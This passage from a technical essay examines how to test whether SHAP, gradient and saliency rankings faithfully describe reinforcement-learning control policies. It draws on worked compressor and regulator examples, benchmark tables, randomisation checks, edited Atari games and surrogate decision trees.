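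A stabilising input can score low because the policy uses it well. The compressor policy keeps the pressure error near zero, so pressure has small SHAP values. If the pressure reading freezes at its target, the policy no longer corrects a surplus of air. In the plant that Bezold and colleagues simulated, a constant surplus of 0.05 cubic metres per step would raise the pressure from 8 bar to 9 bar in a minute. An operator could not predict this failure from SHAP values computed in normal operation.

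The Hopper result therefore refutes a claim about performance, but it doesn't show that the SHAP values misdescribe the commands. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that different outputs can earn the same reward, so explaining a network's outputs is different from explaining an agent's success. To check a claim about commands, the engineer can blind the input in recorded states and measure how far each command moves, without letting the altered command affect the next state. The average movement equals the mean absolute SHAP value for a linear policy, but not for the policy xy². There, setting either input to its average of zero moves the command by 0.17 on average, so the test ranks the inputs equally, whereas SHAP ranks x first and gradients rank y first.

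Average returns can also hide what blinding does. When Engelhardt and colleagues blinded the swimmer to the angle of its front tip, it did very well in some episodes and came to a standstill in others, so the average return described neither. The rear joint has to swing to the side opposite the tip. The tip's angular velocity is zero at both ends of its swing, so without the angle the policy can't tell which side the tip is on.

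Blinding inputs one at a time misses those that can substitute for each other. Engelhardt and colleagues found that removing several inputs together often destroyed performance even when removing each one alone had little effect. For example, a policy that uses the higher of two similar forecasts can work with either one, but fails when both are removed. An engineer who plans to remove five low-ranked sensors therefore needs to test the policy with all five blinded at once.

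Two sensors that always agree can cause the opposite error. In the policy a = 10x₁ − 9x₂, when both sensors read x, freezing x₂ at zero changes the command from x to 10x. Blinding would therefore make both sensors look crucial, as gradients and marginal SHAP do. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that changing one input while ignoring its links to the others can create an invalid state and misleading importance scores.

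Returns from a limited number of episodes also contain sampling error. In tasks with a finite set of states, a model checker can remove this error by computing probabilities over every possible course of events. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applied a model checker to a treatment policy with 47 inputs, in a simulation built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy achieved the best possible survival probability, but removing and shuffling inputs showed that it relied mainly on past doses, not on the patient's changing condition. Gross suggests that such a policy could fail outside its training data, a weakness that can't be detected from its survival probability.

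### Retraining without an input

Engelhardt and colleagues tested whether Hopper needs every input by training new policies, each with one input set to zero throughout. Performance recovered to a return of about 3,000 or more for eight of the 11 inputs. The exceptions were the torso angle, the thigh angle and the foot's angular velocity. No retrained policy matched the original policy's return of 3,660.

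Retraining without a sensor tests the task more than the original policy, because the new policy can learn to use other readings that carry similar information, such as those from a duplicate sensor. It can therefore refute the claim that the task needs that sensor, but not the claim that an existing policy uses it.

Retraining can also test whether the top-ranked inputs are sufficient. Researchers used integrated gradients to rank the sensor readings of a simulated four-legged robot, sorting the 64 inputs into nine groups. Joint positions, the direction of gravity, the body's linear velocity and its angular velocity made up about 80 percent of the total importance. New policies that used only some or all of these four groups achieved 94 to 99 percent of the original performance in trotting, bounding and getting up after a fall. Policies that used only the other five groups reached 12 percent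 of the original forward speed in trotting and 6 percent in bounding.

These results support the ranking, but a difference in starting poses may explain part of them. The policies with fewer inputs began each training episode from hand-designed poses, while the policies with all inputs began from random ones.

The return after retraining also depends on how easily the algorithm finds a good policy. The robot could get up after a fall about as well with the five low-ranked groups, but training succeeded much less often. Useless inputs can also hinder training. In a continuous control problem from *MDP Playground* (2019), a collection of simple test tasks, adding irrelevant dimensions lowered performance. So if the return rises after an engineer removes an input, the reason may only be that the task became easier to learn. The engineer needs several training runs per input to separate such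 effects from luck.

### Masking inputs and adding noise

Other tests alter inputs in recorded states and check whether the policy's output changes as the ranking implies. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, compared seven attribution methods in this way. Four of their measures are:

- AIM: the share of actions that stay the same after zeros replace the k most important inputs. Lower is better.
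- AUM: the same share after zeros replace the k least important inputs. Higher is better.
- PGI: the average change in the output after adding a little random noise to the k most important inputs. Higher is better.
- PGU: the same change for the k least important inputs. Lower is better.

The researchers combined the results for all values of k. The tables show the scores for two tasks, a lunar lander with eight inputs and a pole-balancing cart with four.

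| Masking with zeros | Lunar Lander AIM | Lunar Lander AUM | Cart Pole AIM | Cart Pole AUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 0.134 | 0.960 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 0.377 | 0.740 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.203 | 0.614 | 0.268 | 0.827 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.203 | 0.618 | 0.260 | 0.837 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 0.613 | 0.564 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.382 | 0.353 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
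| SARFA | 0.388 | 0.363 | 0.602 | 0.558 |

| Adding noise | Lunar Lander PGI | Lunar Lander PGU | Cart Pole PGI | Cart Pole PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 5.258 | 4.895 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| DeepSHAP | 5.988 | 4.321 | 0.651 | 0.324 |
| GradientSHAP | 5.963 | 4.317 | 0.655 | 0.312 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.930 | 4.375 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| TabularLIME | 6.179 | 3.755 | 0.646 | 0.329 |
| Perturbation saliency | 4.847 | 5.528 | 0.411 | 0.569 |
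| SARFA | 4.953 | 5.169 | 0.503 | 0.569 |

A random ranking would have equal AIM and AUM on average in the masking test, and equal PGI and PGU in the noise test, so a ranking that does no better than this fails. TabularSHAP, which explains a tree model trained to copy the policy, has the best masking scores in both tasks. But it fails the noise test on Cart Pole, where noise in the inputs it ranked unimportant changed the output more than noise in those it ranked important. TabularLIME passes the noise test on Cart Pole but fails the masking test.

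DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and integrated gradients pass both tests. Their scores are close, as expected of methods that all multiply gradients or similar ratios by the distance from a baseline. The benchmark includes neither plain gradients nor KernelSHAP, so it doesn't show which of the two would do better.

The compressor policy shows why different tests can support different rankings. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves the command by 0.016 on average when added to pressure and by 0.005 when added to the forecast. Replacing each input with its average moves the command by 0.10 for pressure and 0.15 for the forecast. The noise test would therefore confirm the gradient ranking and the masking test would confirm the SHAP ranking, because each test makes the kind of change that the corresponding method measures. Masking with zeros adds a complication, because zero is an ordinary reading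 for some inputs but an extreme one for others, such as the forecast, where it means that the factory needs no air.

Xiong and colleagues also calculated each measure twice, once with inputs ranked by absolute score and once by signed score, and reported the better result. Perturbation saliency and SARFA give only positive scores, so their two rankings are identical and only the other methods could benefit from this choice.

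The benchmark's fifth measure, relative input stability, is the largest relative change in an explanation divided by the relative change in the input that caused it. Lower values mean more stable explanations. DeepSHAP was the most stable method on Lunar Lander, and integrated gradients was the most stable on Cart Pole. But a method that gave the same scores in every state would be perfectly stable, so stability can't show that a ranking is right.

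Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking perturbation-based saliency maps for explaining Atari agents*, also found that results depended on the choice of test. They started from a fully altered game image, restored the highest-ranked pixels first, and measured how quickly the agent's output recovered. Methods that blacked out pixels to compute their scores did well when the starting image was black and poorly when it was random noise. When they started from noise and measured the agent's preference for its chosen action, random saliency maps beat every method in the main comparison in two of the four games.

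### When the tests contradict each other

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when one removes the inputs that an explanation names. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when one keeps only those inputs. Infidelity compares the change that the scores predict with the change that occurs:

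infidelity = E[ (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² ],

where φ is the list of scores and I is a random change to the inputs.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict. Suppose a command is max(A, B) + C, with A = B = 0.5 and C = 0.2, and a missing input counts as zero. One explanation ranks A first and another ranks C first. Removing A changes nothing, because B is still 0.5, while removing C lowers the command by 0.2, so C scores higher on comprehensiveness. Keeping only A gives a command of 0.5 and keeping only C gives 0.2, so A scores higher on sufficiency.

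In a linear policy, infidelity favours gradients by design, because the gradients are the policy's weights, which predict every change in output exactly. In the compressor state p = 0.05, d = 0.9, the SHAP value for pressure is −0.10. Multiplying it by a pressure change of 0.01 gives a predicted difference of −0.001, but the true difference is −0.02. This mismatch doesn't make the SHAP value wrong, because SHAP values aren't meant to be used as slopes.

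Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring faithfulness is incomplete without specifying what the explanation claims, so the choice of criterion must be justified by how the explanation will be used. For a control policy, comprehensiveness suits an engineer worried about losing a sensor, and sufficiency suits one who wants to know which few sensors could reproduce the command. Checking that the scores add up to the right total suits neither purpose, and Sarpong and Commey point out that methods with that property built in pass the check trivially.

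Agreement between attribution methods can be a poor guide to the result of such a test, as one experiment from outside control research shows. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features of a language model and then altered them. In a linear model, SHAP, integrated gradients and a third method gave identical results, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the size of the effects and near zero with their direction. The linear model's weights, which are its plain gradients, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction.

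### Randomising the network

A ranking that describes what a policy has learned should change when the learning is undone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the attribution maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, but guided backpropagation produced almost the same maps with random weights, so those maps were weak evidence of what the network had learned.

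The signs of the integrated gradients scores changed almost at once, but their absolute values kept much the same order. This is because the method multiplies each gradient by the input's distance from a baseline, which doesn't depend on the weights. This matters for controllers because global importance also discards signs.

Suppose an analyst draws the two weights of a linear compressor policy at random from the same normal distribution. The forecast input varies five times as much as the pressure input, so SHAP ranks the forecast first in 87 percent of these untrained policies. Plain gradients agree with SHAP about the top input in 63 percent of them, and gradients rescaled by standard deviation agree in all of them. So if both methods rank the forecast first in a trained policy, that is weak evidence that it learned to rely on the forecast.

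For a real policy, the engineer can create, say, 100 untrained networks with the same architecture, compute both rankings on the same states, and record how often each input ranks first and how often the methods agree. If pressure also ranks first in most untrained networks, training doesn't explain its rank. If the methods agree as often on untrained networks as on trained ones, their agreement comes from the architecture, the states or the scaling. Bezold and colleagues ran part of this test with the compressor agent they stopped after five training iterations, but without the gradient ranking.

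Huber and colleagues applied layer-by-layer randomisation to agents for four Atari games. One popular method blurs parts of the image, and its maps changed little when they randomised the output layer. The test had exposed a poor choice of output, because the method measured the change in all the Q-values together. When they measured only the Q-value of the chosen action, the maps depended much more on that layer.

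Passing the randomisation test proves little, however. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show that maps of random noise get excellent scores, because they never resemble each other. They also explain why a correct ranking may survive partial randomisation. If a policy's first layer ignores a valve position, no change to the later layers can make the command depend on it, so the valve should stay at the bottom of the ranking. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than gradients under randomisation, but better when the researchers covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

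The outcome can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) constructed tasks on which guided backpropagation and plain gradients did equally well. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising a model's weights changes DeepSHAP's maps.

### Policies with known answers

The most direct test of an attribution method uses a policy whose dependence on each input is already known. Control theory supplies a convenient case, the linear-quadratic regulator. When the system is linear and the cost is quadratic, the best policy is a = −Ks, and the gains K follow from an equation. For example, let

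x′ = x + a + noise, with a cost of x² + a² at every step.

The best gain is 0.618, so the best policy is a = −0.618x. An analyst can add a second input z, a random number that affects neither the system nor the cost. The correct gradients are then −0.618 for x and 0 for z in every state. The correct SHAP value for x is −0.618 times the deviation of x from its mean, and for z it is 0.

The published work closest to this test is *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains agents on a linear-quadratic regulator. It compares their performance with the known optimum, but doesn't carry out the test, which would require comparing their attributions with the known gains.

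If a trained network gives z a nonzero score, the attribution method may be wrong or the network may respond to z. *ReCCoVER* (2022) adds a passenger description to a simulated taxi task. The description influences where passengers want to go, but the agent already observes the destination and should ignore the description. If the agent still learns to use it, a high score is correct and reveals a fault in the policy.

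An analyst can avoid this ambiguity by building the answer into the network. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses hand-built networks because a network trained on data with a planted pattern may not use the pattern. For a control policy, the analyst can set every first-layer weight from z to zero. Gradients and marginal SHAP must then give z exactly zero, and any other score is an error in the calculation. Conditional SHAP may still give z credit if z is correlated with other inputs. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) takes a similar precaution when testing a SHAP method for language models, scoring only cases in which the added noise has no effect on the output.

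The known answer in a test must also be for the same quantity that the attribution explains. Beechey and colleagues describe a grid world in which moving north is best in every square. No input contributes to performance, because an agent that saw nothing could make the same moves and earn the same return. Yet SHAP values computed on the predicted return can be nonzero, because knowing the agent's position improves the prediction. An analyst who read those values as contributions to performance would fail the test, even though the values were computed correctly.

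Some checks test only whether the attributions were calculated correctly. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) compared GradientSHAP with KernelSHAP, run to convergence, on an industrial grinding process. The correlation exceeded 0.99 for all but one of the scalar inputs, which supports using GradientSHAP, the faster method, on that system.

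A linear regulator is also an easy case because both methods recover its gains. It can expose a programming error but not the problems that arise in nonlinear policies. Harder test policies would include a steep switch, such as clip(10x, −1, 1) + 1.2y, an interaction such as xy², and a pair of duplicated sensors. The correct gradients and SHAP values for these policies are known, as are the cases where the two rankings should disagree.

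## What a correct ranking leaves unsaid about the learned rule

Policies that behave in opposite ways can share the same ranking, even one that passes all of these tests. The ranking reflects the size of each input's effect, but not its direction, its shape or the conditions under which it occurs. It also describes single commands, while an engineer is usually responsible for the policy's behavior over a whole run.

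### Direction, shape and conditions

Compare the policies

a = 2x + y and a = −2x + y,

where x is a control error, y is some other reading, and both are independent and uniform on −1 to 1. Each policy has mean absolute gradients of 2 for x and 1 for y, and mean absolute SHAP values of 1 and 0.5, so their bar charts are identical. Suppose the plant responds as x′ = x + 0.5a. With y at zero, the second policy removes any error in one step, while the first doubles it at every step. An error of 0.01 grows past 1 in seven steps.

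Both methods compute a sign for every state, and the absolute value then discards it. Averaging the signed gradients would recover it here, giving 2 and −2 for x. Averaging signed SHAP values would not. Beechey and colleagues prove that if one computes conditional SHAP values from the states a policy visits, each input's signed values average to zero over those states. The reason is that every coalition value is itself an average of the policy's output, and

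E[ E[π(S) | S_C] ] = E[π(S)]

whichever inputs C are known. Adding an input to a coalition therefore changes nothing on average. A better summary is the correlation between an input's reading and its SHAP value, which is 1 for x in the first policy and −1 in the second.

Policies can also respond to an input in differently shaped ways and still produce the same ranking. The policies 3x + y and 3|x| + y both have mean absolute gradients of 3 for x and 1 for y. Their SHAP scores for x and y are 1.5 and 0.5 under the first policy, and 0.75 and 0.5 under the second, so both methods rank x first for both policies. But the 3|x| term pushes in the same direction whether the error x is positive or negative, so it corrects errors on one side and worsens them on the other. Its signed gradients for x average zero, as they would for an input that the policy ignores.

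Averages over states also hide rules that apply only near a limit. Take the compressor policy a = 0.2 − 2p + 0.6d and add a cut-out that sets the command to zero whenever the pressure error p exceeds 0.098, which happens in 1 percent of states. Pressure's global SHAP importance rises from 0.100 to 0.103, and the forecast's stays at about 0.15. The mean gradient for pressure falls from 2 to 1.98, because the gradient is zero inside the cut-out and the jump adds nothing to the average. A network would have a steep ramp in place of the jump, but a sample of a few hundred states can easily miss it. An engineer who looked only at the bar chart of importances could not tell whether the policy has a cut-out.

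### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

All these scores explain commands. Beechey and colleagues call this explaining behaviour, and distinguish it from explaining outcomes, such as the return, and from explaining predictions, which are estimates of those outcomes. The three differ widely in their example of two road signs. The first sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the second points left and reads 2 miles. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and arriving gives 10, so the return is 8 from the first sign and 9 from the second.

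| Quantity explained | First sign: arrow | First sign: distance | Second sign: arrow | Second sign: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When SHAP is applied to the return, a coalition's value is the expected return if the vehicle knows only the coalition's readings at this junction but has all its readings elsewhere. At the first sign, both routes are equally long, so the return is 8 even if the vehicle turns at random. SHAP therefore gives neither reading any credit, although together they determine the turn. At the second sign, a correct turn gives a return of 9, while a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map and gives −1. Without either reading, the vehicle would turn correctly half the time, so its expected return would be ½·9 + ½·(−1) = 4. Either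 reading alone is enough to avoid the mistake, so the two share credit for the increase of 5.

That equal split depends on what the vehicle would do with partial information. If it follows an arrow when it has one and turns at random when it doesn't, the arrow receives all 5 and the distance receives none.

The predicted return averages 8.5 over the two signs. Either reading alone identifies the first sign and lowers the estimate to 8, so the two readings split the change of −0.5 equally and each receives −0.25. These scores describe what an observer could infer from the readings, whether or not the vehicle uses them.

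Confusing explanations of behaviour, return and predicted return can reverse a conclusion. Beechey and colleagues describe a noughts-and-crosses agent that has to block its opponent's winning move. The opponent's two marks receive the highest scores for the return. Every square scores zero for the predicted return, because every game ends in a draw with best play on both sides and the prediction is therefore always the same. Several earlier studies applied SHAP to a value function, which estimates returns. A reader who took such scores as an explanation of behaviour would wrongly conclude that this agent ignores its opponent.

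For the compressor, likewise, a high score for the forecast does not show that the forecast saves electricity.

### From one command to a whole run

An input's effect on one command can differ greatly from its effect on the whole run, because each command changes the readings that follow. Suppose a tank's pressure error changes as x′ = x + a, and the policy is a = −k(x + b), where b is a constant offset in the sensor. The offset changes the first command by 0.1b when k = 0.1 and by 0.5b when k = 0.5, so attribution would rate the second policy five times as sensitive to the sensor. Both policies keep adjusting until the reading x + b is zero, so the true error ends at −b in both cases. The policy with k = 0.1 takes longer, covering 90 percent of the distance in 22 steps rather than 4.

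Scores computed on the return account for only some of this feedback. In Beechey and colleagues' definition, the agent lacks the hidden inputs only in the state being explained. This isolates the role of one state but doesn't describe a permanently failed sensor, which blinding tests cover. To trace the effect of a particular disturbance, an engineer can run the simulation twice with the same demand and random numbers, alter the reading in one run, and compare the pressures over time.

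### "Anticipates demand" and "respects the limits"

Bezold and colleagues write that their compressor policy "anticipates future demand" and "consistently respects system boundaries". Attributions can support only part of either claim.

The demand forecast is an input to the policy, so a high score for it shows that the commands respond to a prediction made outside the policy. That response may not be anticipation. The smallest policy receives a forecast for the next five seconds and no reading of current demand. If demand changes little in five seconds, the forecast is close to a reading of current demand, and it would score just as high for a policy that only matched supply to present use. The policy with five forecast values could look further ahead, but both methods ranked the four later values below one of the compressor levels, which is mild evidence against long-range anticipation.

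A direct test would be to give this policy a forecast that stays level for 20 seconds and then jumps, and check whether the compressors speed up before the jump reaches the first forecast value. Running the policy on forecasts that arrive 25 seconds late would then show whether speeding up early helps.

A top rank for pressure is weak evidence that a policy has internalised its safety limits. The policy a = 0.2 − 2p + 0.6d responds to pressure with the same slope everywhere and has no term for a limit, yet it would stay within one as long as demand varied gently. A policy that had learned to treat the limit differently should respond differently near it, so testing for this requires states near the limit. If the limit is not among the inputs, even a policy that passes this test can't adapt when the plant's operator lowers the limit.

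Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning. Their own 2023 paper is a cautionary example, because they accidentally swapped the scores of two inputs in a taxi task and published an interpretation of the swapped scores. They later said that this interpretation was not entirely incorrect but had considered only some of the coalitions.

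### Stories tested by editing the game

The best-known test of such interpretations used game-playing agents. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* collected 46 claims based on saliency maps. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experiments. The researchers then tested three explanations of this kind. They trained agents on two Atari games, Breakout and the maze game Amidar, in a reimplementation that let them move objects or change the score. For each edited game, they computed saliency maps from gradients, by blurring parts of the image, and by masking whole objects.

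In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The maps highlighted the area around a gap in the wall, which fitted a popular claim that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. If so, the highlighted area should have moved with the tunnel. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting grew weaker on the left and stronger on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern.

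In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers fixed the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These edits changed the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency hardly changed, and the correlation between the two changes was between 0.04 and 0.27. The saliency maps correctly identified the score as something the agent used, but they did not show which changes to the score would lower its reward.

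The third explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, since these seemed more salient. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

The researchers concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their evidence covers two games and one training algorithm. The Breakout and enemy experiments measured how saliency changed after each edit, not how the agent moved, so they show only that the proposed explanations don't follow from the maps. Finding out whether the agent aims at tunnels would require tracking the paddle.

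Later work measured performance directly, using edited versions of Atari games. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 versions of 16 games, and Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, expanded the collection to more than 224 versions of over 33 games. Their clearest example is Pong. Importance maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as expected if the agent watches the ball. But the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and agents learn to infer the ball's height from that paddle. They play worse when the opponent is hidden or moves differently. A ranking with the ball and paddles at the top would therefore be correct but still suggest the wrong rule.

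Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of agent on edited versions of 17 games. Most of the edits made the game easier, such as stopping all the traffic in a road-crossing game, yet every kind of agent scored significantly lower. In a study with 128 people, the players adapted far better than the agents, so the edits had not simply made the games harder. But an edit that a person finds trivial can still produce an image unfamiliar to the network, so a drop in score doesn't always identify a shortcut. The Pong edits are more convincing evidence of one because they target a single suspected cue.

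The same approach works in a plant simulator. Forecast and demand normally rise together, but an engineer can raise the forecast while keeping demand low, then watch how long the compressors follow the forecast once the pressure starts to climb.

### Dependence plots, sweeps and interaction values

Some methods, such as dependence plots, recover part of what a ranking omits. A dependence plot shows an input's signed SHAP value against its reading, with one point per state. For −2x + y the points for x fall on a descending line, and for 3|x| + y they form a V. The compressor's cut-out would appear as a sudden drop at the right-hand edge if the sample included high enough pressures. Bezold and colleagues explained 120 states, and a random sample of that size has a 30 percent chance of including none from the top 1 percent of pressures.

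Interactions make these plots harder to read. In the policy xy², with both inputs uniform on −1 to 1, the SHAP value of y is ½x(y² − ⅓). At every reading of y, the points average zero, and only their vertical spread shows that y matters. The plot doesn't show that x causes the spread.

An input sweep avoids the question of how to share credit among inputs. It directly shows the sign and shape of the policy's response and any threshold, and it is a simple case of the repeated evaluation that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend over attribution for well-defined questions. However, it is hard to choose values for the inputs that stay fixed. A sweep of the forecast at normal pressure, for example, would miss the cut-out. Sweeping two inputs together at 50 values each is easy, since it takes only 2,500 runs of the policy, but a grid with ten values for each of nine inputs takes a billion, and many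 of those combinations would never occur in the plant. Sweeps of any size also leave out feedback.

Interaction values show which inputs act jointly. For two inputs and a fixed reference state, the interaction is

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither),

where "first only" means that the second input keeps its reference value. For xy² at x = y = 1, with a reference of zero, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the whole effect requires both inputs. For the higher of two forecasts, 0.5 and 0.4, it is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0 = −0.4. The negative sign means that each forecast can stand in for the other, which matters to anyone planning to remove one. Nine inputs have 36 pairs and 27 inputs have 351, so the results soon become hard to survey. Pairs also can't fully describe a rule that needs three inputs at once, such as one that applies only at high pressure, with a low forecast and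 with the large compressor running.

### Readable copies of a policy

A surrogate policy is a simple model with an explicit rule that imitates the trained policy. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, build surrogates from SHAP values with a method called SILVER. They compute the list of SHAP values for each sampled state and group similar lists into as many clusters as there are actions. They then find points midway between clusters, look up the states those points came from, and fit a linear formula through those states as the boundary between two actions.

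For one agent that balances a pole on a cart, the result was

f = −0.5x − 0.687v − 1.09θ − ω − 0.018,

where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The surrogate pushes left if f is positive and right otherwise. Unlike a bar chart, the formula shows that the cart moves towards the side on which the pole is falling.

Surrogates for policies trained with three algorithms all reached the maximum reward of 500 in ten test episodes. Any competent controller reaches 500 in this task, so the score doesn't show that the surrogates choose the same actions as the original policies. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, two of the three surrogates did better than the policies they were meant to explain, which means they behaved differently.

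One advantage of readable rules is that anyone can check them. The printed MountainCar rule for the PPO agent pushes left when 0.35x − v − 0.3 is positive. In the standard version of the task, x never exceeds 0.6 and the speed never exceeds 0.07, so the expression is always negative and the car would always push right, which can't get it up the hill. The printed coefficients therefore probably use a different scale from the simulator or differ from those that Li and colleagues tested.

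SILVER also handles only two actions. With more, a state may lie close to several clusters at once, as Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. They kept the boundary points but labelled each one with the trained policy's action. Their later method, ReShap, drops the boundary points and trains the surrogate on every state the policy visits, labelled with the policy's action. SHAP values help people interpret the result but play no part in choosing the training states, so the success of a ReShap surrogate is not evidence for the SHAP ranking.

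The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original policy's. It omits the A2C agents for the two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner, because those agents took the same action at every step.

| Task and training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
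| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| Lunar lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Linear regression failed partly because it treats action numbers as quantities, as if "fire main engine" (2) lay halfway between "fire left engine" (1) and "fire right engine" (3). Qian and colleagues also blame small errors that build up over an episode until the lander crashes. A compressor's command is a real quantity, so the first problem would not arise there, but small errors could still build up.

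The last row shows why return is a poor measure of a surrogate's accuracy. The decision tree chose the same action as the DQN policy in 78 percent of states but earned less than half its return. Logistic regression agreed in only 73 percent but earned almost twice the return. Qian and colleagues treat return as their main measure, which suits someone who wants to replace the policy. An engineer who wants to keep the policy and understand it needs the rate of agreement, preferably broken down by region, because the 22 percent of states where the tree disagrees could include every state near a limit.

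The lunar lander's inputs are physical quantities, so its trees can add information to a ranking. SHAP ranked vertical velocity first for all three algorithms. The tree for the PPO agent also starts with vertical velocity, and one of its branches fires the main engine when the craft is falling faster than one threshold and turning no faster than another. The branch shows which way velocity affects the action and under what conditions, which the ranking does not. For the Atari games, the inputs are 16 numbers that a network extracts from the image, so a threshold on feature 13 explains little. The published diagrams show only the top three levels of each tree, but the returns in the table come from the full trees, so readers can see only part of the rule that produced those returns.
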